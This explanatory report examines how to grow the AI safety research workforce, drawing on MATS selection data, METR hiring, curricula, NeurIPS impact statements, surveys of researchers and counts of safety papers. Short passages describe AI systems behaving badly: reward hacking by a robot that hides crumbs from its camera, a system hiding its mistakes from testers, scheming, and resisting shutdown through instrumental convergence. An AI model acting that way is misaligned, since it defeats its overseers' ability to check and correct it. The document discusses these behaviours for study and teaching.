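In summer 2026 a language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then graded the rest against written criteria, and the best went on to the mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. The numbers come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

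| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Attracted interest from at least one mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

For experimental research, the most popular track, MATS combined the grades as follows:

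score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

It first multiplied the grade for research skills by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the mentors' subjects, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring subject and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. If two applicants both earn 8 out of 10 on every criterion, the one with directly relevant experience scores 8 overall, and the one from a distant subject scores 0.50 × 4.8 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 = 6.4.

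This 40 per cent discount happens to match the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues estimate for switching to a new field, so it may be a fair guess at how well newcomers will do at first. But a mentor can teach newcomers much of what they lack, so the discount may keep out some of the people who would gain most from a fellowship.

Applications are a poor guide to how well people will do. MATS (2026) compared what it knew about applicants with the ratings mentors later gave them, and found that the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports almost no correlation between those scores and mentors' ratings. This may be partly because people with low scores rarely got in, which left little variation to study.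 The ratings are also crude, since a mentor who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate them highly on the others.

A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted who got in better than any other kind of reference. Such people may be good judges of safety research, but our engineer may not know any of them, and this somewhat supports the criticism that the field is too closed.

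### Where alumni work

MATS reports that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. An earlier MATS announcement put the figure at 80 per cent of pre-2025 alumni, and said that 10 per cent had co-founded active AI safety start-ups. The newer figure may be lower because it includes more recent graduates, who have had less time to find a job. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, says in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

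These figures have no comparison group, so we can't use them to work out how many people MATS brought into the field. Its fellows were keen and able enough to beat 94 per cent of applicants. If half of them would have found safety jobs anyway, MATS raised the share by 25 percentage points, not 75. A better test would follow the 63 applicants who were ranked by mentors in 2026 but ended up on the waiting list, and compare them with the fellows who only just got in. The two groups should be fairly similar, but with so few people the test could detect only a large effect.

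In a survey in the third quarter of 2025 that drew 123 replies, 32 alumni told MATS that the programme had improved their research or technical skill, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that they had got a reference from their mentor. Much of the benefit may therefore be that employers can recognise good applicants more easily, which is useful but adds less to the field's total ability than teaching does. Alumni who were doing well were probably more likely to reply.

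Some fellows end up making AI more capable. A 2024 MATS report on its alumni lists three who described their work as AI capabilities, including two at Anthropic who work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. The true number may be higher, because only 46 per cent of the alumni surveyed responded. A funder who agrees with Christiano that most AI work merely speeds things up should count these people as a drawback of the programme.

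### A fellowship or a doctorate

Our engineer could instead apply for a doctorate in an ordinary computer science department, which often takes five years or more. This gives her time to work on one hard problem, recover from a failed idea and learn to judge other people's research, whereas a twelve-week fellow has to choose a project she can finish quickly. A doctoral student also has much longer to build a publication record. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60 per cent of fellows told MATS that their publication record was still an obstacle to a career in alignment.

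A doctorate in computer science keeps its value if a student loses interest in safety or the funding disappears, since she will have learned methods that the rest of the field respects. But her department will judge her by the standards of computer science, and her supervisor may know little about safety, so she may spend a year on an approach that safety specialists already know doesn't work.

Fellows get expert help, but mostly on subjects that mentors already study. In the winter 2023–24 programme, 52 per cent of the fellows' presentations to MATS featured interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer. If a university filled its ten posts from that group, it might get five people with similar expertise.

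The field can also change quickly while a student is training. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the main conferences rose 38-fold. A student who chose her topic in 2020 might have found her original problem much less important when she finished in 2025. But she would also have been one of the few people with five years' experience just as employers wanted them.

A student could also combine a doctorate with the MATS programme, whose summer 2026 session ran from June to August, and bring what she learned back to her department. A university that wants specialists could encourage this and ask an outside researcher to help supervise any student whose professor doesn't know the subject. This would probably be cheaper than setting up a separate doctoral programme, and it would give students both the expert help and the time.

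### Which people are in short supply

There is no general shortage of people who want to do safety research. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that applications to the program rose from 878 to 2,210 over four cohorts. MATS could have trained 50% more people if suitable mentors had had room for the 63 on its waiting list. It's harder to say how many of the other applicants could have succeeded, because a mentor with one place has little reason to rank twenty people.

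Employers describe a shortage of more senior staff. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what advanced AI systems can do on their own. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it could not hire enough researchers because it lacked talent, not money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR had about 35 employees at the time. One METR research advert, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), offered $285,548 to $503,116 a year.

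On 14 August 2026, METR announced it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. At the top advertised salary, that would pay 140 researchers, four times its staff, for a year, although METR has other costs. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the Business Insider article, Barnes would like a team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, particularly about how AI systems reason internally.

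Money is still part of METR's difficulty in filling jobs, and an economist might suggest that it offer more. Its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that METR's pay is close to what AI companies offer but doesn't include shares. Since a company's shares may be worth millions, half a million dollars a year may not be enough to attract a researcher. METR already says in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it might pay exceptional researchers much more than the advertised range.

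Higher pay can also move specialists between employers without adding to their number. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (September 2026), Benton announced that he was going to METR. The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026) reports that Josh Engels had also left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. These moves added two independent evaluators but no new safety researchers. They may still be worthwhile, since METR can criticise a company more freely than the company's own staff can. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind now have gaps to fill, and Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes Barnes as calling both METR and the safety teams inside companies "woefully under-resourced" for the speed of AI development.

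Judging by the METR advert, the field seems to lack managers who can evaluate research on a range of problems, give useful feedback and notice early when a project is going wrong. A twelve-week fellowship is unlikely to teach anyone to do this. Fellowship programmes also need these people as mentors, and METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, both supply mentors to MATS. Mentoring leaves these researchers less time to test models.

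Funders also compete for specialists. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for Coefficient Giving, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next few years, but very few people can find and vet good projects. Coefficient Giving is hiring, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. Still, the claim fits with what METR reports, and judging a proposal takes much the same knowledge as supervising a project.

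A funder can get round this by backing a person with an outstanding record in another subject. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the approval came 12 days after the first conversation. Such people already know how to lead research, so they could relieve the shortage faster than students. They would still need specialists like Levine to tell them which theorems matter for safety.

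### The appeal to change career at once

In late 2026 the careers charity 80,000 Hours made an unusually urgent appeal. Rodriguez's *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety* asks people who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. The appeal includes people who now work on other important problems, such as saving children's lives.

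She argues that AI companies may soon leave the development of new models almost entirely to AI systems. If that happens, humanity could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, with systems smarter than people that nobody can control. Safety organisations have work and funding but can't find the right people. Anyone who waits until they feel ready may therefore join the field too late.

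Rodriguez illustrates the cost of waiting with a calculation by Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving. In general terms it is:

share of useful time lost = delay ÷ (time left − time needed to switch)

If one year is left and switching to AI safety takes three months, somebody who starts now has nine useful months, and a month's delay loses 11 per cent of them. If ten years are left, the same delay loses less than 1 per cent. A doctorate makes no sense in the first case but may be an excellent choice in the second. If only one year is left and switching takes the whole year, even somebody who starts now has no useful time.

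Rodriguez says that safety organisations want people who already understand the field and can direct their own work. She adds that many people who look into switching drop out when they see how much effort it takes. She also discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and supports some of the groups she recommends.

Two of the three things Zabel says most people should do are influencing AI companies and influencing policy, and an experienced lawyer or campaigner may be useful there without a research mentor. The third, for researchers, is safety work that can produce results quickly, which leaves little time to train anybody.

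### Whether fast recruitment overloads mentors

Training new researchers takes time from experienced ones, who are already scarce. If each fellow needs half a day a week from a mentor, 120 fellows take up the equivalent of 12 full-time researchers. At that rate, if MATS had admitted all 519 people who attracted a mentor's interest in 2026, they would have taken up the equivalent of 52 full-time researchers, or about half the working time of its 100 mentors. Mentors could give each fellow less attention, but then weak projects would go on for longer before anyone noticed.

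A programme that recruits more mentors might have to accept worse ones. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS had advisers rate possible mentors and set minimum ratings partly to get good mentors and partly to have enough of them for 80 fellows. To take 160 fellows, it would have needed many more highly rated possible mentors, lower minimum ratings or more fellows per mentor.

Some evidence suggests that standards have not yet fallen. MATS found that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. However, mentors may compare fellows with one another rather than with a fixed standard, so the average could stay much the same even if quality fell. The ratings also don't yet cover the summer 2026 cohort.

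A larger pool of applicants should help mentors find better people, but only if mentors can recognise them. Because applications predict so little about how well fellows later do, doubling the pool may improve the cohort less than hoped, while doubling the number of applications to assess. The appeal would help most if it attracted people who can already run a research project.

The best reply to the worry about overload is that some fellows will become mentors themselves. If one fellow in ten can lead a project after three years, a cohort of 120 will supply 12 research leads who can train others. This is a good reason to expand training now if AI develops slowly. But somebody who shares Rodriguez's fear about the next 12 to 18 months can't count on mentors who will be ready in three years. The more urgent the situation, the more sense it makes to recruit people who need little training rather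 than take experienced researchers away from their work to teach.

### Academics who leave for companies

Companies also recruit the people who train researchers in universities. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) say that friends and colleagues have left posts at leading universities, including Stanford and the University of Texas. They fear that as professors and students move to AI companies, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build.

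A professor who moves to an AI company may do better safety research. Frazier points out that company staff can use models months before the public can, and a researcher needs access to the newest model to find out whether it deceives its users. At a company, she can also warn colleagues about a fault before they release a product. If the most useful safety problems concern the newest models, a university that persuades her to stay might slow her research.

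When a professor leaves for a company, her students lose a teacher. Suppose she supervises five doctoral students at a time and each takes five years, so one finishes every year on average. If she leaves twenty years before she would have retired, the company gains one researcher and the university trains up to twenty fewer. Some of those students will find another supervisor, but in a young specialty, nobody else in the department may know the subject.

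She may still teach by mentoring, since many MATS mentors work at companies. But twelve weeks with a fellow does not replace years with a doctoral student, and her employer can ask her to stop mentoring when a product is late. Fellows whose mentors, references and future jobs all come from a few companies may also find it harder to criticise those companies.

Universities can't match company salaries, but they can make it easier for researchers to come back. Aaronson, for example, went to OpenAI on leave. A department could offer its safety specialists leave too, or let them split the week between the university and a company, with a written right to publish and supervise students. If they leave permanently, the department will also have nobody to teach its researchers who work on safety only occasionally.

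## Attempts to involve every computer scientist

Few people can supervise safety research, and it takes years to train more. Universities could instead teach all students about safety, and conferences could require all authors to consider the harm their research might do. Nobody would have to change fields, so the pivot penalty hardly applies. But a student may get only a lecture or two on safety, and an author may spend only an hour thinking about harm, just before a deadline.

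People have tried both approaches, although mostly to make computer scientists think about the effects of computing on society in general, not just AI safety.

### Teaching every student

Computer science departments can base their degrees on a model curriculum. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, published the first one in 1968, and a new edition now appears about every ten years. Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2024) produced the latest, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023), for the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and, for the first time, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, universities and colleges around the world use these guidelines.

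CS2023 divides computer science into 17 knowledge areas, such as operating systems and data management, and divides each area into units. The CS Core consists of the topics that every graduate must know. Kumar and colleagues kept it to a minimum because computer science keeps growing, so anyone who wants to add AI safety has to argue for it over everything else that students could learn.

One of the 17 areas is called Society, Ethics, and the Profession. It has 11 units on subjects such as privacy and methods of ethical analysis. Of the other 16 areas, 12 have a unit of the same kind, so a student who takes courses on graphics, algorithms and security should therefore meet ethical questions in all three. An article by Hurley (2024) sums up the intention in its title, *Why Prof. Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics ‘unavoidable’ in computer science*.

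AI safety is much less prominent. None of the AI area's 12 units has "safety" or "alignment" in its title, although one is called Applications and Societal Impact. The only unit in any area with "safety" in its title is in the operating systems area. Titles are a weak guide to what students learn, since a lecturer could easily cover reward hacking in the machine-learning unit. Students can also learn useful methods from the software engineering units on testing, reliability and formal methods. A graduate might therefore know how to look for faults in a program but never have considered a system that works properly but pursues the wrong goal.

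The guidelines are only recommendations, but accreditation puts more pressure on departments. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (2025), a review of ethics requirements in computer science degrees, explains that ABET, an accrediting body, expects degrees to cover the effects of computing on people and society. Students must also learn to take legal and ethical principles into account in their work. A department could probably meet these criteria with good teaching on privacy and discrimination, without mentioning the loss of control over an AI system.

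The review also describes teaching ethics either in a separate course or within ordinary technical courses. Using the second approach, a lecturer could demonstrate reward hacking to a machine-learning class with a simulated cleaning robot that hides crumbs from its camera. The demonstration takes an hour, reaches everyone in the course and presents the fault as an engineering problem, much as Kohli would want. But the lecturer needs to understand the problem well enough to answer questions, and one hour leaves no time to discuss why a better camera might not solve it.

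A separate course gives students time to compare several problems and read the arguments against taking them seriously, but an optional one will mainly attract students who are already interested. A university with a few specialists could ask them to write short modules for colleagues to teach. This would take less of the specialists' time than supervising a fellow and reach many more people.

Model curricula also change slowly. CS2023 took three years to write, and if the next edition also comes a decade after the last, it will appear in about 2033. Research on AI safety has been changing much faster. Kumar and colleagues added a chapter on generative AI, but it mainly concerns how such systems could change computer science education. A department that wants its students to learn about current safety problems will have to choose the material itself.

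It should also decide what it wants the teaching to change. An exam shows whether students remember what reward hacking is, and a questionnaire shows whether they think it matters, but neither shows whether they will look for it at work. To find out, a university could teach the module to half its classes, chosen at random. Months later it could give all the students a project in which a system gets a high score by cheating, and count how many in each group notice without a hint.

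### The NeurIPS broader-impact statement

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS required every submitted paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible consequences for society, both good and bad. The organisers said researchers should consider harmful uses of their work and what would happen if it failed. The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers could write that it did not apply to very theoretical papers. Reviewers could refer a paper to a team of ethics experts.

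In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to see whether the authors had in effect opted out. Authors had done so in about 10 per cent of all the papers. The share could be anywhere from 7 to 11 per cent, depending on how we count 74 ambiguous statements, such as one saying that a method "brings risk" with no explanation.

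| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Even among theory papers, three-quarters included a statement when they had explicit permission to omit it. However, half of all statements were no longer than 138 words. The differences between subjects are not surprising, because it is easier to predict the effects of a system that reads X-rays than those of a faster way to train any neural network. But they do suggest a weakness in asking for these statements, since the general technique may end up in many more products than the X-ray system.

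Authors also preferred to discuss benefits. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement. Only 37 per cent of statements contained a synonym of "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues admit that these measures are crude, since an author who mentions a use in healthcare probably means it as a benefit without using any such word. But Nanayakkara and colleagues found the same tendency when they closely read a sample of 300 statements. Ashurst and colleagues report that some authors in that study left out harms altogether or stated that there were none.

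The same sample shows which harms came to mind most easily. Bias appeared in 24 per cent of the statements, robustness and reliability in 21 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent, and the environment in 10 per cent. The word "safety" occurred 202 times in the full collection, so at most 11 per cent of authors used it, and many of them may have been thinking of self-driving cars or medical devices. The requirement prompted authors to write down concerns they already had but didn't help them find new ones.

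NeurIPS authors also spent little time on their broader impact statements. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault in which the great majority of respondents had spent less than two hours on the statement and just under half had spent less than one. Two hours for each of the almost 1,900 accepted papers would come to about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work by one specialist.

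### From a statement to a checklist

The organisers dropped the compulsory section after one year. They had surveyed authors and concluded that people wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these matters. Ashurst and colleagues add that the section's purpose had never been clear. Some authors may have confused it with the "broader impact" section of a grant application, where applicants usually aim to advertise the benefits.

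In 2021 NeurIPS gave authors a checklist instead. In its guidelines, it told them to answer each question with yes, no or "n/a" and to point to the relevant part of the paper. One question was whether they had discussed any possible negative effects on society. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) describes such a discussion as encouraged but no longer required.

The change gave authors clearer instructions, but they now had to fit the discussion of harm within the page limit, though the organisers also raised that limit (NeurIPS, 2021). An author with a page to spare can use it to describe a possible misuse or to report another experiment, and reviewers will probably give more credit for the experiment.

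The two conferences now have different rules:

| Conference | What authors provide | Does a discussion of harm count towards the page limit? |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | A section on broader impact | No |
| NeurIPS 2021 | A checklist | Yes |
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist | Yes |
| ICML 2026 | An impact statement | No |

ICML allows eight pages for the main paper and unlimited space for the impact statement. It exempts position papers from the statement, since they should explain their impact anyway.

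Neither conference puts much pressure on authors to change their research. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS makes the checklist compulsory but tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper. Reviewers can send a paper to an ethics committee, which can comment on it but not reject it. Only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. NeurIPS does set some firm limits. For example, it does not accept research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits the circulation of work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity.

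This leniency is reasonable, because authors would keep quiet about dangers if admitting them led to rejection. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations and possible harm. But an author who describes a serious danger and does nothing about it can expect much the same treatment as one who spends a month reducing it.

The rules also cover some harms better than others. NeurIPS's code of ethics covers harms including accidents, misuse, surveillance, deception, discrimination and damage to the environment. It doesn't specifically mention systems that escape their developers' control, although a conscientious author could raise this under safety. ICML strongly encourages authors to propose ways to reduce the risks they identify, but accepts that they need not deal fully with speculative or unforeseeable uses of general-purpose methods. This is fair to a student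 who has improved a training algorithm and can't know who will use it. But the rules therefore require authors to say least about the risk that worries Christiano most, because the systems he has in mind would probably come from many general-purpose improvements.

### Awareness, disclosure and changes to research

A requirement on authors could help by making them aware of a danger, leading them to disclose one they already knew about, or changing the research they do. The NeurIPS statements provide some evidence about the first two effects but almost none about the third.

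The requirement probably raised awareness a little. Most authors wrote a statement, and some of those who supported the requirement told Abuhamad and Rheault that thinking about the question was the most valuable part. About 16 per cent of those surveyed sought outside help, so the requirement led to some conversations that might not otherwise have happened. But we don't know how many authors learned anything new, because nobody tested what they knew beforehand.

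The evidence for disclosure is stronger because the statements are public. Anyone can read what nearly 1,900 research teams were willing to say about the effects of their work and see which problems they rarely mentioned. Ashurst and colleagues think this could help the field find neglected issues. However, the teams were describing their own work to people who would decide whether to publish it, and many authors worked for companies with products to sell. Around 38 per cent of the papers had at least one author from industry.

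A statement written at the end of a project can hardly change how the authors carried it out, though it might affect their next project or lead them to delay the release of a model. NeurIPS encouraged authors to look at the checklist early, hoping that it would influence the work itself, but people who find it in the submission template will often have finished their experiments. We also can't detect the most important change by reading accepted papers, because a researcher who thought about the consequences and abandoned a dangerous project wouldn't submit a paper or a statement.

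A university or a funder could ask the same questions before the research begins, when plans are still easy to change. It could ask a random half of its applicants to describe how their project might cause harm and what they would do about it, then compare the two groups' research plans a year later. NeurIPS already carries out randomised experiments on its review process, so conferences know how to run such trials. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether writing these statements changes the research.

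### What AI researchers know about safety

Authors can only disclose dangers they recognise. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with machine learning experience how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and from machine learning in general. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS.

One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals. Russell's household robot can't cook dinner if somebody switches it off, and a floor-cleaning robot has the same problem. A sufficiently capable robot might therefore resist being switched off, whatever its job is.

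| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% |
| Markov random fields (a specialised statistical model) | 41% |

Many machine-learning researchers evidently don't know the vocabulary of AI safety. But two in five also didn't know about Markov random fields, so some of this is a normal result of specialisation, as Jones would predict. The few safety researchers who responded were slightly less familiar with ideas from machine learning.

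People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Teachers and conference organisers may get better answers by asking whether a system might resist correction than by using the technical term.

Many researchers seem to think that somebody should study catastrophic risks from AI, whether or not they expect a catastrophe. About 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often wastes time. But 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate the risks, and 35 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly. Field also cites the much larger AI Impacts survey, in which roughly 40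 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent.

Field's figures may not show what most researchers know and think today. He emailed 1,090 people and only about 10 per cent replied, and those who already cared about safety may have been more likely to do so. If so, the typical researcher knows even less about safety than the respondents and worries less about it. The answers are also more than a year and a half old, and views on whether AGI is "too far away" to worry about may have changed considerably since.

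Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a badly behaved system, compared with 41 per cent of the others. If ignorance causes the difference, teaching should reduce it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern. The sample also included safety researchers, who know the terms and tend to be worried. Some of the correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks (r = −0.23).

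Some sceptics may simply disagree. One respondent wrote that the most pressing danger was evil companies that use AI unethically, rather than an evil AI. Someone who holds this view could know all the safety literature and still choose to work on something else.

Field also ran a small experiment that was close to a test of a very short lesson. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages and asked their opinions before and after. Three passages were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or human extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to show that the readings had any effect. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, it gives little reason to hope that five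 minutes of reading will change a researcher's mind.

The choice of material may matter more in a longer course. Field reports that the around 100 AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 preferred technical texts by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical ones. Russell's passage was also the best received in Field's own experiment. A lecturer could therefore start with a system that students can train and break themselves, and leave arguments about superintelligence until later.

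### What people can contribute in a few hours

In an hour or two, an author can report where her method failed, which tests she skipped and what data she used. She already knows these facts, so nobody else can report them as easily. She can also name an obvious misuse or ask an expert to look at something that worries her. Even if most statements are dull, one that alerts a company to a serious fault could justify the time everyone else spent on theirs.

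A careful analysis takes much longer. The longest NeurIPS statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper presenting its language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the team had joined the project mainly to do this analysis. The rule for all researchers gave this analysis a place in the paper, but it was done by people who had time set aside for it. Most academic teams have nobody to assign to such a task.

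Conferences could make better use of reviewers' short contributions by passing them to specialists. NeurIPS reviewers can already refer papers to ethics specialists. The same system could help with AI safety if reviewers knew which signs to look for and safety researchers were among those receiving the referrals. A reviewer would need only a few minutes to notice that a system had learned to hide its mistakes from its testers, but a specialist might need a week to work out whether this was a harmless oddity. A conference that received twenty thousand papers could therefore refer far more of them than its specialists could read.

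We can learn little from this evidence about the hundred computer scientists who might spend half a day a week on safety. Each would have nearly 200 hours a year, about a hundred times what most authors spent on a NeurIPS statement. That is enough to take a proper course, reproduce someone else's result or test a colleague's model thoroughly. A university could fund ten of them for a year and ask a specialist to judge their work before paying for the other ninety.

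## Which problems broad participation covers and which it leaves out

Suppose a university pays its hundred computer scientists to spend half a day a week on safety and lets them choose their own problems. The best available guide to their choices is what researchers at the main conferences already work on. Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and gave each a main topic.

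### What safety researchers publish

| Main topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Robustness to hostile inputs | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Tests for harmful or untrustworthy output | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
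| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Other topics | 81 | 3.7% |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72 per cent of the papers. The four topics closest to catastrophic risk, which are scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations, control and biological risk, make up 1.3 per cent, or 28 papers in six years. A system schemes if it secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a system could, for example, help someone build a weapon. Control is research on preventing harm even from a system that is trying to cause it.

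The 1.3 per cent depends on which topics we include. Scalable oversight and agent foundations also matter for systems more capable than people, and adding them raises the share to 8 per cent. But agent foundations has hardly grown, from about six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent over that period because nearly all the growth was in other topics.

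Safety papers also rarely discuss harm to particular groups of people. Only 11 per cent of their abstracts contain even one sentence about harm to people or social groups. Eight papers mention race, and none makes it central. These numbers are low partly because Silva and Oduro classified most research on social bias as ethics. However, they also found papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. Those papers present the harm as an ethics problem, so an engineer who builds such a filter and reads only safety papers may never learn of it.

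### Why so few papers deal with catastrophe

Researchers may choose topics that suit the methods they already have. Attacking a chatbot, or training one to refuse dangerous requests, takes ordinary machine-learning skills, and reviewers know how to judge the result because it is usually a score. Control research deals with systems that work against their developers, and reviewers may doubt that such systems will ever exist. If this is the main explanation, the hundred computer scientists would produce a lot of red-teaming and very little control research.

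Alternatively, researchers may do this work but publish it elsewhere. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports, and the conference tracks for new datasets and benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a large study of safety benchmarks, is missing from their count because it appeared in one of those tracks. A company that tests whether its model could help make a virus also has good reasons to keep the details private.

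The labels may also undercount work on the four catastrophic topics. The language model that sorted the papers could record a second topic for each, but the published table counts only the first. A paper on detecting deception inside a network might therefore count only as interpretability. If 5 per cent of the papers in the three largest topics had one of the four catastrophic topics as their second, the total for those four would rise from 28 to 107, which is still only 5 per cent of safety papers. We also don't know how reliably the model told the four topics apart. A second model chose the same broad group for 85 per cent of papers, but all four topics belong to one group.

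Counting the second topics would show how much work is missing from the counts based on labels. Sorting a sample of preprints, workshop papers and company reports in the same way would show how much work appears outside the conferences. We would also need the rejected papers to distinguish what researchers choose to work on from what reviewers accept. If researchers submit many papers on control and reviewers reject most of them, conferences need different reviewers, but if hardly anyone submits such papers, somebody has to pay people to work on control.

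For now, the first explanation has the most independent support, since Myers found that medical scientists strongly prefer topics close to their past work.

### Old work under a new name

Some researchers may join AI safety just by relabelling their work, which means describing what they already do in the terms of a newly favoured subject. Suppose a computer scientist who has spent years making chatbots better at arithmetic wins a safety grant by arguing that a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is safer. She may be right, but if she would have done the same work anyway, the grant has not produced any extra safety research.

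Relabelling isn't always dishonest. An engineer who proved that a drone would never hit the ceiling was doing safety work before anyone called it that. A funder can ask applicants what they will do differently now that the subject is safety, such as running a new test or studying a failure they used to ignore. Keyword searches won't do much to identify relabelled work, because relabelled papers use the right words and so do some unrelated papers. "Alignment" can also mean lining up two images.

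Ren and colleagues describe three ways ordinary AI research comes to count as safety research. People assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is about safety. To look responsible, companies present more capable models as safer. And researchers describe their work as safety research because funding is available for it. Ren and colleagues do not estimate how common each is, but they do test whether the field's own benchmarks distinguish safety from capability.

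### Comparing safety scores with capability

Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone presents an improvement in capability as progress on safety. They began by giving 26 chat models a capability score. They took each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them all on the same scale. The score is a weighted sum:

capability score = w₁ × (result on benchmark 1) + … + w₁₂ × (result on benchmark 12)

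They chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the combination of results on which the models differ most. The resulting score captured 71 per cent of the variation between the models. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. The correlation is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.8, or 80 per cent.

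In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
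| Discrim-Eval | It treats people of different ages, genders and races alike | 33.2% |
| GCG | It resists computer-generated attacks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The capability score captured 71 per cent of the variation across the 12 ordinary benchmarks, so those benchmarks must have correlated with it at roughly 84 per cent, the square root of 0.71. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with it almost as strongly, so they were almost interchangeable with capability tests, at least for ranking models.

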